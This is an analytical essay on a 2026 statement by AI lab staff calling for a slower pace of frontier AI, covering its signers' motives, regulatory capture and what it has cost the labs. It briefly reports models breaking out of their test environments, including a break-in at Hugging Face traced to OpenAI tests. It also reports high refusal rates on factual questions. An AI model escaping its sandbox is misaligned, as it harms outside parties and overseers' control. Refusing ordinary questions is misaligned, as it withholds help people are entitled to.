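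In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. Both companies published their results that August, including findings unfavourable to their own models. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said access for safety testing could continue. The two labs could evidently cooperate on testing while competing for customers. But neither had to show the other an unreleased model, which a rival would need to see to check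 a promise to slow down.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists from China and Western countries since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Zhang Yaqin, the former president of Baidu. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that governments could verify.

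These scientists raised the main worry of the July 2026 signers more than two years earlier, and their group included Chinese participants, which the later statement lacked. Most of them were academics, though, and could not commit a lab to anything. The July signers included people who decide what labs train, but they left the international part of the work to governments.

### Concern for others, or fear for oneself

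Some signers worried about people with no stake in the industry. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, for instance, mentioned workers, democratic institutions and the environment. Such comments require no sacrifice, and critics dismissed the statement as virtue signalling. That criticism doesn't fit the 267 anonymous signers very well, since they got no public credit for signing.

Resignations are better evidence. Jacob Coxon, whose name was on the July list, left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to work on independent evaluations. Both gave up jobs at a company that was about to sell shares to the public. One researcher's departure hardly changes the chance of a disaster, so someone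 who cared only about surviving it could have stayed and kept the salary. Moral conviction explains these departures better, though two cases are weak evidence of what motivates the other thousand.

Fear of a shared disaster fits the statement itself better. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and signed in July, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anyone who believes this has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, and a lab may have one too, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

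This explanation also accounts for the conditions signers attached. A person who thinks racing is wrong might want their own lab to stop even if its rivals don't, while someone who fears a disaster that any lab could cause will see less point in stopping alone. Most signers' comments are closer to the second view. Those comments don't rule out concern for others, because the disaster they describe would kill strangers too.

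### Professional ties across companies

Safety researchers at rival labs read the same papers and often change employers. Coxon came to Anthropic from OpenAI. John Schulman, the first name on the July list, helped found OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also backed Anthropic in court during its dispute with the Pentagon. People with such ties may see themselves as members of a profession, with duties that don't depend on who pays them.

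If professional norms were the main reason for signing, people in similar jobs should have signed at similar rates in every lab. Anthropic's much higher rate is evidence against this explanation, unless it employs proportionally more safety researchers. The published list can't settle the question, because hundreds of signers gave no job title and many others gave only "Member of Technical Staff".

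Norms may have enabled the statement more than they motivated it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the United States, know that the others also want to slow down. A list of names can help create that knowledge even if the signers have different motives.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture among the first criticisms of the statement. This is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. An audit that costs $20 million a year would add about 0.05 per cent to a computing bill as large as Anthropic's, but would use up a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. A limit on the speed of progress could also preserve the leaders' position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that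 racing is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

The best evidence for the charge is that the two leading labs endorsed the statement, one of them helped write it, and nearly half of the first-day signers worked for the other. But the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines also signed, even though their labs were behind and would have been hurt by a limit that kept the labs in the same order.

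Some signers responded to the charge of regulatory capture. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI wrote that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" but that governments needed to understand what was coming. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines said that he had signed partly to prevent a rushed mechanism that would leave AI in a few hands. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led to accusations of capture. The design of the rules will matter more than what the signers say they want. Requiring every developer to have a licence would protect the leading labs, while they would be burdened by a rule that placed evaluators only in the largest labs.

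OpenAI's lobbying complicates the charge. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that it had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted expensive rules to keep out competitors should have welcomed those audits. OpenAI looks more like a company that supports restraint in general but resists particular rules that would bind it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* had argued that democratic processes, not any one lab, should decide the pace of AI, so the company could object to state laws without contradicting itself. But that position also delays binding rules on OpenAI until Congress acts.

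### What it has cost the labs so far

Staff risk little by signing a statement, particularly when their employer agrees with it. Letting outsiders watch a lab train its models is riskier, because they may see its mistakes and methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, including four at Anthropic. Disclosure can damage a company, so it is some evidence of concern for others, but the evidence is weaker when the victim already knows. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and told the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause some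 of its training. A profit-seeking company would also stop work to fix a failure that serious, so the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up its lead to protect others.

The race continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about five weeks after it endorsed the statement. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing would make a long slowdown expensive.

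Some people thought the labs didn't need to wait for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately. Schulman had also wanted labs to start designing one before the government got involved. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it, but it doesn't stop one lab from slowing down by itself.

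In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He also said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier to check, for instance by confirming that a lab had held back a profitable model while a competitor released a similar one.
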